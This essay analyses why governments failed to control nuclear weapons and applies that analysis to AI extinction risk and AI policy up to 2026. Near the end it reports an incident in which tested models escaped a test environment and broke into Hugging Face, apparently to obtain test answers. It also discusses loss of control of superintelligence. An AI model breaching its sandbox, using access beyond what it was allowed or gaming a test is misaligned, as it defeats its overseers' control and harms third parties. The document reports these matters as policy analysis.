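Several of these causes influenced decisions in the 1990s. In 1994 the Clinton administration reviewed American nuclear policy and kept many warheads in reserve in case Russia became hostile again. It would have had less need for this reserve under a world government. Britain's first Trident submarine went on patrol that December, more than ten years after the government had chosen the missile to deter the Soviet Union. Cancelling Trident by then would have been expensive and embarrassing.

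France's experience shows the limits of lock-in. In the mid-1990s, France stopped making bomb material, closed its Pacific test site and scrapped its land-based missiles. These were large parts of a nuclear industry, with jobs and careers attached, and the government gave them up within a few years. But it kept its nuclear-armed submarines and aircraft. A belief that France must always have a deterrent would explain why such large cuts stopped there, while lock-in alone would not.

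Some scholars think governments missed a real chance after the Cold War. Rendall argues that Gorbachev had opened the way to a different kind of international politics, but that the West put less effort into building a lasting peace than into winning the Cold War. NATO moved towards Russia's borders, and the wars in Kosovo and Iraq weakened the practice of working through the Security Council. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, similarly argues that the liberal international order prioritised spreading liberal internationalism and maintaining the nuclear order, leaving the threat of nuclear war in place. Critics can reply that Central European countries asked to join NATO because they feared Russia, which suggests that the old rivalry had only partly ended.

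Even so, states probably had the least to lose by disarming in the 1990s. The United States had no equal, Russia wanted Western help, and China had a small arsenal. But the public had stopped worrying about nuclear war, so politicians had little to gain from a difficult campaign for disarmament. In 1946 many people had thought disarmament was urgent, but governments did not trust each other. Lock-in and the ideology of nuclear order help to explain why officials did not act without public pressure when trust improved. Rivalry, which Sears emphasizes, helps to explain why the opportunity has since passed.

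The institutions that were supposed to lead gradually to disarmament are now struggling. The 2026 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus, which prolonged a deadlock of more than sixteen years, according to *Lessons for Nuclear Proliferation from the Myth of Orpheus* (Bandarra, 2026). France, meanwhile, is giving more countries a stake in its arsenal. Rethinking Security's *The dangerous logic of Europeanizing nuclear deterrence* (2026) reports that the "forward deterrence" strategy President Macron announced in March involves closer nuclear cooperation with eight European allies. Germany will join a high-level steering group and send conventional forces to French nuclear exercises. If relations with Russia improved again, a French president who wanted to disarm would have to persuade those allies as well as the French armed forces.

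## Whether humanity should be an object of security

Explaining why the humanity-centred framing lost is a separate task from judging whether it should have won. A historian can accept that rivalry and technological lock-in defeated it and still be glad, perhaps because she believes that deterrence has kept the peace or fears what governments would have done in humanity's name. Someone else might wish the framing had won but reject Sears's account of why it didn't. Sears attempted both tasks. Before he finished his dissertation on why states fail to protect humanity, he had argued that they should, and he called the policy he wanted *existential security*.

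### Sears's argument

Sears (2020) makes the case in *Existential Security: Towards a Security Framework for the Survival of Humanity*. It has five steps:

1. People have created dangers that could at least cause civilization to collapse and at most end the species.
2. Security means protecting a referent object from threats to its survival, whatever that object is.
3. Protecting humankind from these dangers is therefore a matter of security.
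4. The existing frameworks are poorly suited to the task. *Human security* is mainly about the safety of individuals, and *national security* could even make the dangers worse.
5. Governments therefore need a third framework, with humankind as its referent object.

Sears names mutual restraint and resilience as the means of protecting humanity. Restraint would include agreements not to build or use certain weapons. Resilience is the capacity to survive if restraint fails, for example by storing enough food for a nuclear winter. States and global institutions would share the work and plan for future generations as well as living ones.

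The argument also assumes that governments would handle these dangers better if they treated them as security matters, a premise Sears doesn't list. Most of the objections concern this premise. A critic can accept that nuclear war could end civilization and that national security makes it more likely, and still think that talk of emergency would do more harm than good.

### Real and constructed threats

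One objection is that Sears contradicts himself. In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, he describes humanity's power to destroy itself as a material "revolution" that changed the meaning of security. Yet he explains the behaviour of states with securitization theory, in which speakers and audiences decide what counts as security. Audiences have nothing to decide if the facts settle what security is, and the facts cannot show that audiences decided wrongly if the decision is theirs to make.

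Rita Floyd, an International Relations scholar at the University of Birmingham, agrees in *Symposium introduction* (2022) that a constructed threat can also be real, and adds that only a real threat can justify breaking ordinary rules. Ian Loader, a criminologist who responded to her, also accepts that threats can be real, but thinks the main issue is how people interpret and respond to them. Sears can therefore argue without contradiction that the nuclear danger is physical and that governments have failed to give it the political standing it deserves.

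Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry see a problem in treating risks as threats. A threat can lead directly to harm, whereas a risk is a condition that might make harm possible later. Emergency measures against an approaching army can stop when the army is beaten, but risks never run out, so measures against them can spread without limit. Hobson and Corry cite as a warning the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which they think leads to surveillance of the whole planet.

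Nuclear weapons are a relatively easy case for Sears. A missile on alert, with a target and a crew, is a threat in the ordinary sense. The chance that a faulty radar will lead someone to launch it is a risk, but that risk comes from a known number of missiles in known places. Governments could reduce it by dismantling the missiles, without watching everyone on earth.

### Power in humanity's name

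Hobson and Corry mainly worry about who would act for humanity. Securitization theory took its idea of security from the modern state, in which somebody has the authority to declare an emergency and decide what to do about it. Sears assumes that the same logic works for the whole planet. Hobson and Corry reply that this assumption may bring with it the idea of a world state, or let powerful countries present their own interests as everyone's. An author's summary published by BISA, the British International Studies Association, makes the related point that putting humanity in the state's place requires a political community that somebody can speak for.

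Nuclear history gives this worry some support. The superpowers used the common danger to justify keeping the bomb from others, and Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war for the sake of world peace. Appeals to humanity also harmed people with much less power than the Soviet Union. In February 1946 an American commodore asked the people of Bikini Atoll to leave their homes so that the United States could test atomic bombs "for the good of mankind and to end all world wars". The first explosion came on 1 July, seventeen days after Baruch addressed the United Nations as a fellow citizen of the world. The United States tested 23 nuclear weapons at Bikini by 1958. Some islanders returned in the 1970s but had to leave again because of radiation.

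The word "humanity" can also hide how unequally people bear the danger. Considine argues that people debating nuclear weapons have had a limited understanding of whose survival is at stake. On Rongelap, another atoll in the Marshall Islands, fallout from the 1954 Bikini test burned people's skin and forced them to abandon their homes. Someone who cared only about extinction would have had no reason to object, because the test never endangered the species. Hobson and Corry add that the boundaries of "humanity" have a political history, since Europeans excluded some peoples from it by calling them savages.

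In his 2025 article on existential security and nuclear weapons, Lewis-Jones writes that existential security "dismisses the value of human futures" in which advanced civilization has collapsed. That would deny any value to the survivors' lives, and it treats industrial society as the part of humanity worth saving. But people can oppose extinction without accepting this. They can count the harm to the Marshall Islanders as well as the danger to everyone, and the campaigners against atmospheric testing in the 1950s did something close to that. A test ban in 1946 would also have spared the islanders.

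Sears has a fairly good answer to the worry about power. Mutual restraint would bind the strongest countries most, because they own most of the weapons. Under the current system, nine governments can already endanger people in every other country without their consent. Hobson and Corry's objection is therefore strongest against protection that a few states impose on the rest. But much of it would also apply to mutual restraint if that needed an enforcer, because the enforcer would have the kind of power they fear.

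### The case for less security

The Copenhagen School's preference for desecuritization is a more general reason to be wary. In *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011), Lene Hansen explains that an audience that accepts an emergency lets officials withhold information, including what the audience would need to decide that the emergency should end. She calls this acceptance "a leap of faith". Secrecy around the hydrogen bomb decision, for example, kept most citizens from weighing the advice against the bomb.

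*Reconstructing desecuritisation* distinguishes four ways in which an issue can stop being an emergency:

- *Change through stabilization*: people stop describing the issue in security terms, though a larger conflict continues in the background. Détente is the usual example.
- *Replacement*: another securitization takes its place.
- *Rearticulation*: the parties resolve the underlying danger, and the issue returns to ordinary politics.
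- *Silencing*: the issue drops out of politics, and people who may still be in danger go unheard.

The end of the Cold War seems to have combined the last two. Washington and Moscow largely resolved their quarrel, while people stopped discussing the danger from the remaining weapons.

The large cuts of that period are the best evidence for desecuritization, but the loss of public pressure for further cuts shows the weakness of desecuritization. The rival securitization that Lewis-Jones wants would be a case of replacement.

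Not every emergency measure restricts debate. Bohr proposed openness, which would have given citizens more information about the bomb, whereas Congress responded to the danger with secrecy in the Atomic Energy Act. The effect on debate depends on the measures governments choose, so a general preference for desecuritization cannot settle whether humanity should be an object of security. Loader also observes that critics of securitization tend to assume the alarm is exaggerated without explaining how to tell when it is justified.

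### Floyd's tests for a just securitization

Floyd's *just securitization theory* is an attempt to provide such a standard. She adapted it from the just war tradition, which has long tried to say when a war is permissible and how soldiers may fight it. For her, securitization means taking exceptional measures, and a speech that the audience accepts is not enough. Floyd sets five conditions for starting one:

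1. **Just reason:** there is an objective existential threat, probable enough to endanger the referent object's survival or essential character.
2. **Just referent:** the referent object deserves protection. Human beings qualify in their own right. A state qualifies only if it meets its people's basic needs and respects the needs of outsiders.
3. **Right intention:** the securitizing actor sincerely means to protect that object.
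4. **Proportionality:** the expected good is greater than the expected harm.
5. **Chance of success:** the measures are more likely to work than less harmful alternatives.

Further conditions require officials to address only the threat, do as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights when they carry out the measures. Once the threat is gone, officials have a duty to desecuritize.

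These rules answer some of Hobson and Corry's concerns. A government that used humanity as cover for its own ambitions would fail the third condition, and unlimited measures against vague risks would probably fail the first or fourth. It is also hard to see how nuclear deterrence could meet the second condition, since it involves preparing to kill millions of outsiders whose basic needs the state is supposed to respect. Floyd's summary of her theory doesn't discuss deterrence.

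Floyd does not require the securitizing actor to hold legitimate authority, because private groups can securitize too. She does not require the audience's consent either, an omission Loader finds surprising. The omission matters especially at the scale of humanity, where a small group could sincerely believe it was saving everyone and never ask them. Floyd thinks the conditions on need and sincerity already guard against self-serving actors, but a sincere actor can still be wrong.

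In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, a chapter of her 2024 book *The Duty to Secure*, Floyd separates what actors may do from what they must do. She replaces the fifth condition with a requirement of last resort, under which securitization becomes obligatory only after actors have tried feasible, less harmful options at least once and found that they fail. She thinks leaving actors a choice until then has value, and that trying the alternatives provides better evidence than guessing. She makes an exception where the evidence is already clear, so a government under missile attack, for example, need not try diplomacy before it uses its missile defences.

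Floyd (2024) argues in *Systemic Actors and the Obligation to Securitize* that the duty to act can eventually pass to the United Nations Security Council if states and regional bodies fail. For nuclear weapons, this would make the Council's five permanent members, all nuclear-armed, responsible for protecting the world from a danger they create.

### Lewis-Jones on nuclear politics

Lewis-Jones combines Sears's goal with Floyd's idea of duty. In his 2025 article, he starts by arguing that the wish to survive cannot fully explain why states rely on nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear war would destroy them. He suggests that they also want *ontological security*, a stable sense of who they are. Jennifer Mitzen, whose work he uses, argued that even a dangerous rivalry can provide this, because it gives a state a familiar role and enemy. NATO, for instance, declares that it will remain a nuclear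 alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist.

His remedy in the article is *common security*, an idea associated with the Palme Commission of 1982, in which rivals seek safety together rather than against one another. The great powers would recognize each other's equal right to survival and sovereignty, and then disarm. He thinks this would also end the contradiction between liberal states' commitment to human rights and their threats of mass killing.

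Common security is a better answer to Hobson and Corry than a world state, because it leaves sovereignty with many governments. The psychological part of the argument is weaker. Britain, France and the United States have lived with the supposed contradiction for decades, and it doesn't seem to have troubled most of their voters enough to change policy.

In his conference paper, Lewis-Jones goes further. He applies Floyd's theory to nuclear weapons and concludes that a world government with a monopoly of nuclear force may be "morally mandatory".

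### A world authority with the only nuclear weapons

Suppose the Security Council took control of every nuclear weapon and could stop any state from building more. Floyd's first two conditions are the easiest to meet, because the weapons exist and the people they endanger deserve protection. Floyd sets no exact threshold for how probable a threat must be, but a 2024 wargame cited by Lewis-Jones gives grounds for concern. It simulated an American war with China over Taiwan, and three of its fifteen rounds ended in a large nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties.

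The third condition, that the permanent members sincerely give up their national arsenals, is more doubtful because the arrangement would also make their collective dominance permanent.

Proportionality depends heavily on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose that creating the authority carried a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, because some state would resist, and that afterwards no such war could happen. If the danger without the authority were 1 per cent a year, the plan would take about ten and a half years to avoid as much risk as it created. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would take about 105 years. The calculation leaves out the possibility of a faction seizing the authority's weapons, or of the authority becoming a tyranny that nobody could resist.

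The plan is weakest on its chance of success. Lewis-Jones calls the prospects "marginal" while the great powers compete. Deudney, whose proposals he discusses, considers states far more likely to agree to verified reductions than to create a central body with decisive military power. If Deudney is right, verified reductions are less harmful and more likely to work, so the world authority is not permissible under Floyd's rules, let alone obligatory.

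Another difficulty is that Floyd's rules for ending an emergency would require the authority to give up its exceptional powers once the threat was gone, but people would still know how to build a bomb. Its leaders could always say, perhaps truthfully, that the danger might return. The Copenhagen School's fear of an emergency that nobody can end would then apply to the whole world.

The best argument for Lewis-Jones's position concerns last resort. Arms control has failed to remove the danger, and he points out that the world would recognize a final failure only after a nuclear war. Campbell Craig likewise argues that governments cannot make the necessary compromise after such a war. A rule that told them to wait for conclusive evidence of failure would therefore be useless. But past arms control has cut arsenals without ever aiming for verified reductions deep enough to rule out a nuclear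 winter. States could try such reductions first, and if those failed, they would have a stronger case for an authority that nobody could easily dismantle.

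## What the nuclear case predicts for AI extinction risk

Some researchers fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone. They expect companies to eventually build *superintelligence*, meaning systems far better than people at nearly all mental work, and doubt that anyone will be able to control it. To control it, developers would have to solve *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals they intend. Other people worry more that a hostile country will build superintelligence first. *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of public debate about nuclear weapons and military AI, finds a similar split in how people portray both technologies, either as apocalyptic weapons or as indispensable to national survival.

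If AI resembles the bomb in this way, the explanations for the nuclear failure should help predict how governments will respond to AI. But the explanations lead to different predictions, and each explanation applies only under certain conditions.

### Four conditional predictions

Sears's explanation applies if the great powers expect AI to change their relative strength. Each government would then likely fear its rival's AI more than AI itself. It may still accept safety measures that don't slow its own companies, but would likely refuse any restraint that might make it lose the lead. Warnings about extinction could even backfire, because governments may decide they can't let an enemy have a technology powerful enough to end civilization.

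The lack of a common authority would matter even if the United States and China got along fairly well. Both might sign a declaration that AI endangers humanity, but nobody could punish a government that kept developing it in secret. This explanation therefore predicts shared warnings without enforcement. It applies only between countries, because a government can already inspect and fine companies on its own territory. If it fails to regulate them, there must be another reason.

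If the nuclear case is a guide, officials who expect the harm to come after they leave office will agree that somebody must act eventually, but leave it to their successors. Uchaev and Kvartalnov would expect policy makers to go further and "eternalize" the danger, as they did with the bomb. Postponement should become less common as the expected date gets closer. Distance in time would not explain why a president did nothing despite believing that superintelligence would arrive before the next election.

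Economists have their own versions of the last two explanations. A speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), with advanced AI as one of its case studies, discusses why markets and governments are likely to spend too little on reducing extinction risk. Much of the harm would fall on future generations, who cannot vote or pay for protection today. Safety is also a global public good, so a country can benefit from other countries' efforts without contributing.

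The theory of technological lock-in predicts that people will argue about whether AI is dangerous while governments can still restrict it without much disruption. By the time people agree, hospitals, banks and armies may depend on it.

| Explanation | Applies if | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Great powers expect AI to change their relative strength | Fear of the other state outweighs fear of AI | A leading state gives up part of its lead while the rivalry continues |
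| No common authority | Nobody can inspect or punish states | Warnings without enforcement | Governments accept inspections and penalties without a world government |
| Distant danger | Officials expect the harm after their time | Postponement | Officials act early, or keep delaying once they expect the harm soon |
| Lock-in | Dependence grows faster than agreement about the danger | Dispute while control is cheap, dependence once it is expensive | Governments restrict AI early, or withdraw it after wide adoption |

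One event can support one explanation and count against another. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit their most powerful AI systems but allowed no inspectors, as the superpowers did with biological weapons in 1972. If the limits made either country give up a real advantage, rivalry would have mattered less than Sears expected. The absence of inspectors would still fit the explanation based on lack of authority.

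### Sears on AI since 2014

Sears's own study of AI begins in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the danger to wide attention with *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Governments were more interested in what AI could do for them. In 2017 China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

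Some American officials thought in similar terms. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) counted 696 references to China in a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. When they coded the text by theme, militarization came up about three times as often as regulation.

Sears classed AI as a macrosecuritization failure. Belfield's summary in *Nathan Sears* lists it with the international control of atomic energy among the issues on which the great powers never agreed that extraordinary action was necessary. Sears also planned a paper, "Artificial Intelligence and the Tragedy of Great Power Politics", that would have examined a "superintelligence" scenario and a "doomsday machine" scenario.

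Sears reached his verdict early, defending the dissertation a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so he could not consider the many government and company statements on AI from 2023 to 2026. No AI system at the time could have ended civilization, and few ministers had heard the argument that a future one might. Rivalry explains why governments did so little, but so do the danger's apparent distance and disagreement about whether it was real. The evidence from the years Sears studied is not enough to separate these causes.

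### Whether the danger would ever pass

Bostrom distinguishes *state risks* from *transition risks*. "State" here means a condition, not a country. A state risk, such as nuclear deterrence, lasts as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. A transition risk comes from moving between two conditions and ends once the move is safely complete. Researchers often treat superintelligence as a transition risk, assuming that most of the danger will have passed if developers align the first such system properly.

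*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* draws a lesson from nuclear weapons that depends on doubting this assumption. AI may be a lasting risk because alignment may never be finished. The philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung have argued that alignment could be a long, untidy process, more like curing all disease than curing polio. Even if developers solved alignment once, the solution might not last.

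Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung multiplies a climber's money by five, except the last, which sets off an explosion that kills everybody. Nobody can see which rung is last. Suppose each new generation of AI carried a 2 per cent chance of disaster. Anyone deciding whether to build the next generation would weigh that 2 per cent against large and immediate gains. But over twenty generations, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent.

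If AI is a lasting risk of this kind, postponement and lock-in could affect it much as they have affected nuclear deterrence, and each government could keep finding one more step worth taking. If it is a single transition, governments have one very important decision to get right. A single transition also makes it easier to argue for racing, because the leading country could use its lead to take the dangerous step carefully.

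### The dispute over "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner made that argument for racing in "Situational Awareness", a long essay published in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI and later founded an AI investment firm. He thought AI might match human researchers by 2027 and become superintelligent soon after, and he expected the American government to take over the work in a programme he called "the Project". He wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win."

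Aschenbrenner took misalignment seriously but thought researchers could probably solve it. In his view, a lead of one or two years over China would give the United States perhaps six extra months to work on safety at the critical moment, but a lead of only a month or two would not. The lead was therefore part of his plan for protecting everyone, as well as for defeating China.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies Sears's theory to this plan. It counts 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity" in Aschenbrenner's essay. Of the seven uses of "existential", it finds only one that clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humankind and three that describe a race with China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also class his essay as national securitization, in which the United States represents the "free world" and China is the threat.

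The critic mainly objects that Aschenbrenner was helping to bring about the race he claimed to describe. If officials believe that national survival depends on leading in AI, they will treat safety rules as obstacles and make decisions in secret. They may then keep racing even when they are ahead. American politicians feared a "missile gap" that did not exist, and the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed. The critic also points out that superintelligence may be so expensive that only an emergency government programme could pay for it. If so, campaigning for one would bring the danger closer.

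A race to build superintelligence could also start a war. Aschenbrenner suggested that superintelligence might overcome nuclear deterrence, which would give a nuclear-armed rival a strong reason to attack before it was built. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also warns that AI could upset the balance of power, and proposes a form of deterrence between AI powers. The critic thinks this danger might make both sides more willing to cooperate. In 1946 Stalin wouldn't give up his bomb programme while the United States had bombs, but no country has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to disarm first.

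Some readers replied to the critic that the race comes from incentives, not from a choice of story. Aschenbrenner had considered a treaty and rejected it as unstable. He argued that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind might leave them behind for good, so each would be tempted to break the agreement. In these readers' view, he had only described a race that would happen anyway. Another reader doubted that a pause had enough political support and thought talking to national security officials might be the only realistic option left.

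One reader caught a mistake in the critic's argument that national securitization is "definitionally" dangerous. The critic had reasoned that it leads to macrosecuritization failure, which Sears defines as including states' failure to deal with the threat. The reader replied that a definition can't prove facts about the world. The critic accepted that the wording was poor and admitted having missed Aschenbrenner's passage on treaties, but maintained that even if a treaty would be unstable, a race might not be the best alternative, since governments could still use ordinary regulation or hold back without a formal agreement.

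The word counts show how Aschenbrenner framed AI but not whether he influenced anyone. The United States and China were competing over AI well before 2024, so he didn't start the race. Yet people who describe a race can speed it up. Gordon Dean's case for the hydrogen bomb, for example, depended largely on what people believed about falling behind. To find out whether Aschenbrenner had a similar effect, historians would need records showing that officials changed their plans after reading him.

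His critics would also have to show that a race is more dangerous than the alternatives. International cooperation has its own risks, including the spread of dangerous technology and a global authority that becomes a permanent tyranny. The critics rely on Sears's case studies for this comparison, but those cases cannot separate the effect of the state-centred framing from that of the rivalry behind it.

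Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence within a few years and thought it could be catastrophic, but in his essay he still recommended racing to build it. Of the four explanations, fear of a rival can explain his position, but distance in time cannot.

### AI as a risk to manage

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would prefer governments to treat AI as a risk to manage instead of a threat to defeat. They studied 25 texts by American government bodies, technical experts and the media, and distinguish three ways of talking about a danger:

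- *Threat-based securitization* describes a direct danger to survival, often from an enemy, and justifies secrecy and other exceptional measures.
- *Risk-based securitization* describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions, such as wider safety margins.
- *Normal politics* treats the issue as something to balance against other goods.

They want governments to rely less on the language of threats and, in the long run, to deal with AI through normal politics. Many measures that safety researchers propose don't require an emergency. Governments could require developers to report how they train and test their largest models, much as drug companies and aircraft makers must for their products. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think governments would probably have to securitize AI before they could register, monitor and control every system above a certain level of capability.

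Risk management has drawbacks too. They acknowledge that it can make people feel permanently insecure and come to accept the danger as normal. Nuclear history suggests that it can also prolong the danger. Egeland argues that the arms control American experts favoured in the 1960s, itself a form of risk management, helped to keep the weapons in place. AI companies could likewise comply with reporting rules for years while building the systems the rules were meant to guard against. Regulators of drugs and aircraft learn from accidents, but no regulator could learn from one that caused human extinction. Risk management is therefore better suited to the smaller dangers of AI than to extinction.

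Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also disagree with the view that a national framing is always harmful. They argue that the results depend less on the referent object than on which threat a government fears and what it does about it. A government worried that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons could order its companies to limit what their models can do in biology, which would make other countries safer too. Requiring companies to protect their models from Chinese spies would also help keep those models from criminals. And a country that lost control of an advanced AI system would be in danger along with everyone else.

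They support this argument with the biological weapons case, in which governments acted for national reasons before negotiating the Convention. That case supports them only partly, because the United States gave up little and the Soviet Union cheated extensively. But they are probably right that national security can motivate measures that protect everyone, as long as governments fear the technology more than they fear falling behind.

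### How AI differs from the bomb

A nuclear weapon usually harms its owner only through an accident or an enemy's retaliation, whereas a misaligned AI system could harm the country that built it without any enemy involved. This weakens the prediction based on rivalry, because winning a race does not protect a country that then loses control of the AI it built.

How much it weakens the prediction depends on how likely officials think such a disaster is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lead in AI is worth 10 points to a country, being left behind costs it 10, and a loss of control costs every country 100. If both rivals build superintelligence, neither has a lead, but the chance of losing control rises slightly. One country's average result would then be:

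| | 5% risk (6% if both build) | 20% risk (25% if both build) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this country builds | +5 | −10 |
| Only the rival builds | −15 | −30 |
| Both build | −6 | −25 |

At the lower risk, a country does better by building, whether or not its rival does. So both build and end up worse off than if neither had, as in an ordinary arms race. At the higher risk, a country that expects its rival to stop should stop too, because it would lose 10 points by building alone. But if it expects its rival to build, it still does slightly better by building too.

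Fear of AI can therefore remove the temptation to cheat on an agreement without removing the fear that the other side will underestimate the danger. It also makes the lack of a common authority less important, because inspectors would mainly have to reassure governments that already wanted to stop, which is easier than restraining governments that wanted to cheat. Much of the dispute over Aschenbrenner is about which column is closer to the truth. He thought researchers could probably solve alignment, so the lower risk fits his argument better.

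There has been no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima, which makes postponement and early disagreement more likely. By 1946 people had seen photographs of two destroyed cities, whereas warnings about superintelligence describe something nobody has built. Hiroshima convinced many people that the world needed international control, but it also convinced Stalin that he needed a bomb. An AI disaster could have similarly mixed effects. If a system escaped its developers' control, the humanity-centred framing would probably gain support, but if a hostile government had deliberately used the system, many people would demand more powerful AI for their own country.

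Private companies build the most advanced AI, while governments built the bomb. This weakens the prediction that warnings will not lead to enforcement, at least within countries, because a government has authority over its companies that nobody has over governments. If most of the leading developers were in one or two countries, those countries could restrain them without a world authority. But companies make lock-in more likely. They have investors to repay and customers to keep, they can lobby against restrictions, and they would keep competing even if their governments made peace.

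*Against Aschenbrenner* points out that leading AI companies would find it harder than the oil industry did to dismiss the danger, because they have publicly acknowledged that their products might threaten humanity's existence. It also describes the researchers who worry about AI as unusually well funded. They can campaign in public while the technology is still developing, which secrecy prevented Bohr and the Chicago scientists from doing. In Sears's theory, this would be a domestic advantage for the humanity-centred framing, although the companies have far more money.

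AI also promises benefits throughout the economy, and its users get them immediately. Rendall's description of nuclear deterrence as a front-loaded good may fit AI even better, since deterrence doesn't help people do their work. This difference strengthens the predictions of postponement and lock-in. A government that withdrew a widely used AI system would disrupt businesses and households across the country, while one that dismantles its missiles mainly upsets its armed forces, its allies and the arms industry.

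The effect would be smaller if governments restricted only the most advanced systems before companies released them. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that a moratorium on developing such systems would affect far fewer people than emergency action on climate change. Countries that accepted it could also keep the AI they already had. The Baruch Plan offered the Soviet Union much less, because Stalin would have had to give up the bomb in return for a share in nuclear power, which no country could yet supply.

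## Humanity and nation in AI policy, 2023 to 2026

No country has accepted such a moratorium, but scientists, companies and governments have made enough statements about AI since 2023 to test the four predictions. The questions that distinguished the defence minister from the scientist also apply here: what do the speakers want to protect, what do they fear, what do they propose, and whose consent do they need?

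### From extinction to catastrophe

In May 2023, prominent AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reproduces. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The referent object is humankind and the threat is AI, whoever builds it. The signatories proposed no particular remedy and addressed nobody in particular, which probably made the statement easier to sign, since a company director could agree with all of it and continue building larger models.

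Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, used the nuclear comparison as encouragement. He said that people needed to have the kind of conversations nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed, and that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. That is a generous reading of the nuclear record. Two years later he helped write *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes deterrence between AI powers, so a person can evidently fear for all humanity and still recommend that rival states threaten each other.

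Governments adopted a milder version of the warning that November, at a summit in England. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China. They agreed that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through misuse or because developers failed to align them with human intentions. They did not mention extinction. Their remedy was shared research, further summits and national policies that could vary with each country's circumstances. They asked developers to be open about their safety plans but set no limit on what anyone could build. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer this kind of risk-based language to talk of threats.

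The Bletchley Declaration still counts against the most pessimistic reading of the nuclear case. The Soviet Union was not among the three governments that declared in November 1945 that the bomb endangered civilization. With AI, the United States and China endorsed the same account of the danger before any disaster had happened, although neither had to give anything up to do so.

### Two national plans in one week

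By July 2025 the American government had changed its tone. In his foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump described "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative. The referent object is the United States, along with its workers and allies, and the main threat is that a rival will get ahead. The remedies include lighter regulation, more data centres and tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. The three officials who signed the introduction compared AI with the space race, which they said America had won. The comparison leaves out the dangers of extinction and loss of control, which the space race did not pose.

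The White House did recognize dangers in AI itself. It wanted federal agencies to test whether the most powerful models might help hackers or people making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. But it justified the tests by saying that American models were "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess", so it treated dangers found in American models as evidence of a foreign threat.

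Its firmest safety proposal concerned biology. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic genetic material from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government would enforce the rule instead of relying on promises. An engineered disease would probably cross borders, so the rule would protect foreigners as well as Americans. This supports Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's argument that a government can protect everyone for national reasons.

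Three days after the American plan came out, the Chinese government published its own, in very different language. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity" and makes the United Nations the main channel for governing it. It also insists on respect for national sovereignty. Only one of its thirteen points is mainly about safety, and it recommends risk assessments, a system for testing AI, and sharing information about emergencies. Most of the others concern development, including data, infrastructure, open-source software and help for poorer countries.

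The Chinese plan describes humanity mainly as the beneficiary of AI and hardly ever as its possible victim. Vuori found the same pattern in Chinese statements on nuclear weapons, which invoked the common interests of humankind without suggesting that humankind might die out. The appeal to humanity also suits China, because the plan's call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" would, if other countries heeded it, weaken the American chip controls that hold back Chinese companies.

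China has kept to this position. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a further plan from July 2026, again with measures on data, computing power and open-source development. Officials released it at a conference where Xi Jinping warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and said that its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He described the danger as exclusion from AI, which is remedied by more AI in more countries.

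Some people outside government wanted much more than either plan offered. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. It had over 50,000 signatures, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety.

### The employees' letter

In 2026 calls for restraint began to come from inside AI companies. DigiconAsia reports that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic treated a pause in AI development as an arms control problem. They argued that several large developers in different countries would have to stop together under common rules, and that even sincere restraint between the United States and China could break down if one side feared falling behind. This closely resembles Sears's explanation of why states fail to protect humanity, although it comes from a company taking part in the race.

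In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A recent accident had made their concern easier to understand. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models found an unknown flaw in the test system itself, reached a machine with internet access, and broke into the company Hugging Face, apparently because they had inferred that it might hold the test answers.

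*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reprints the letter. Its signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They said "society at large" might need to buy time, but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world had no tools for slowing down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

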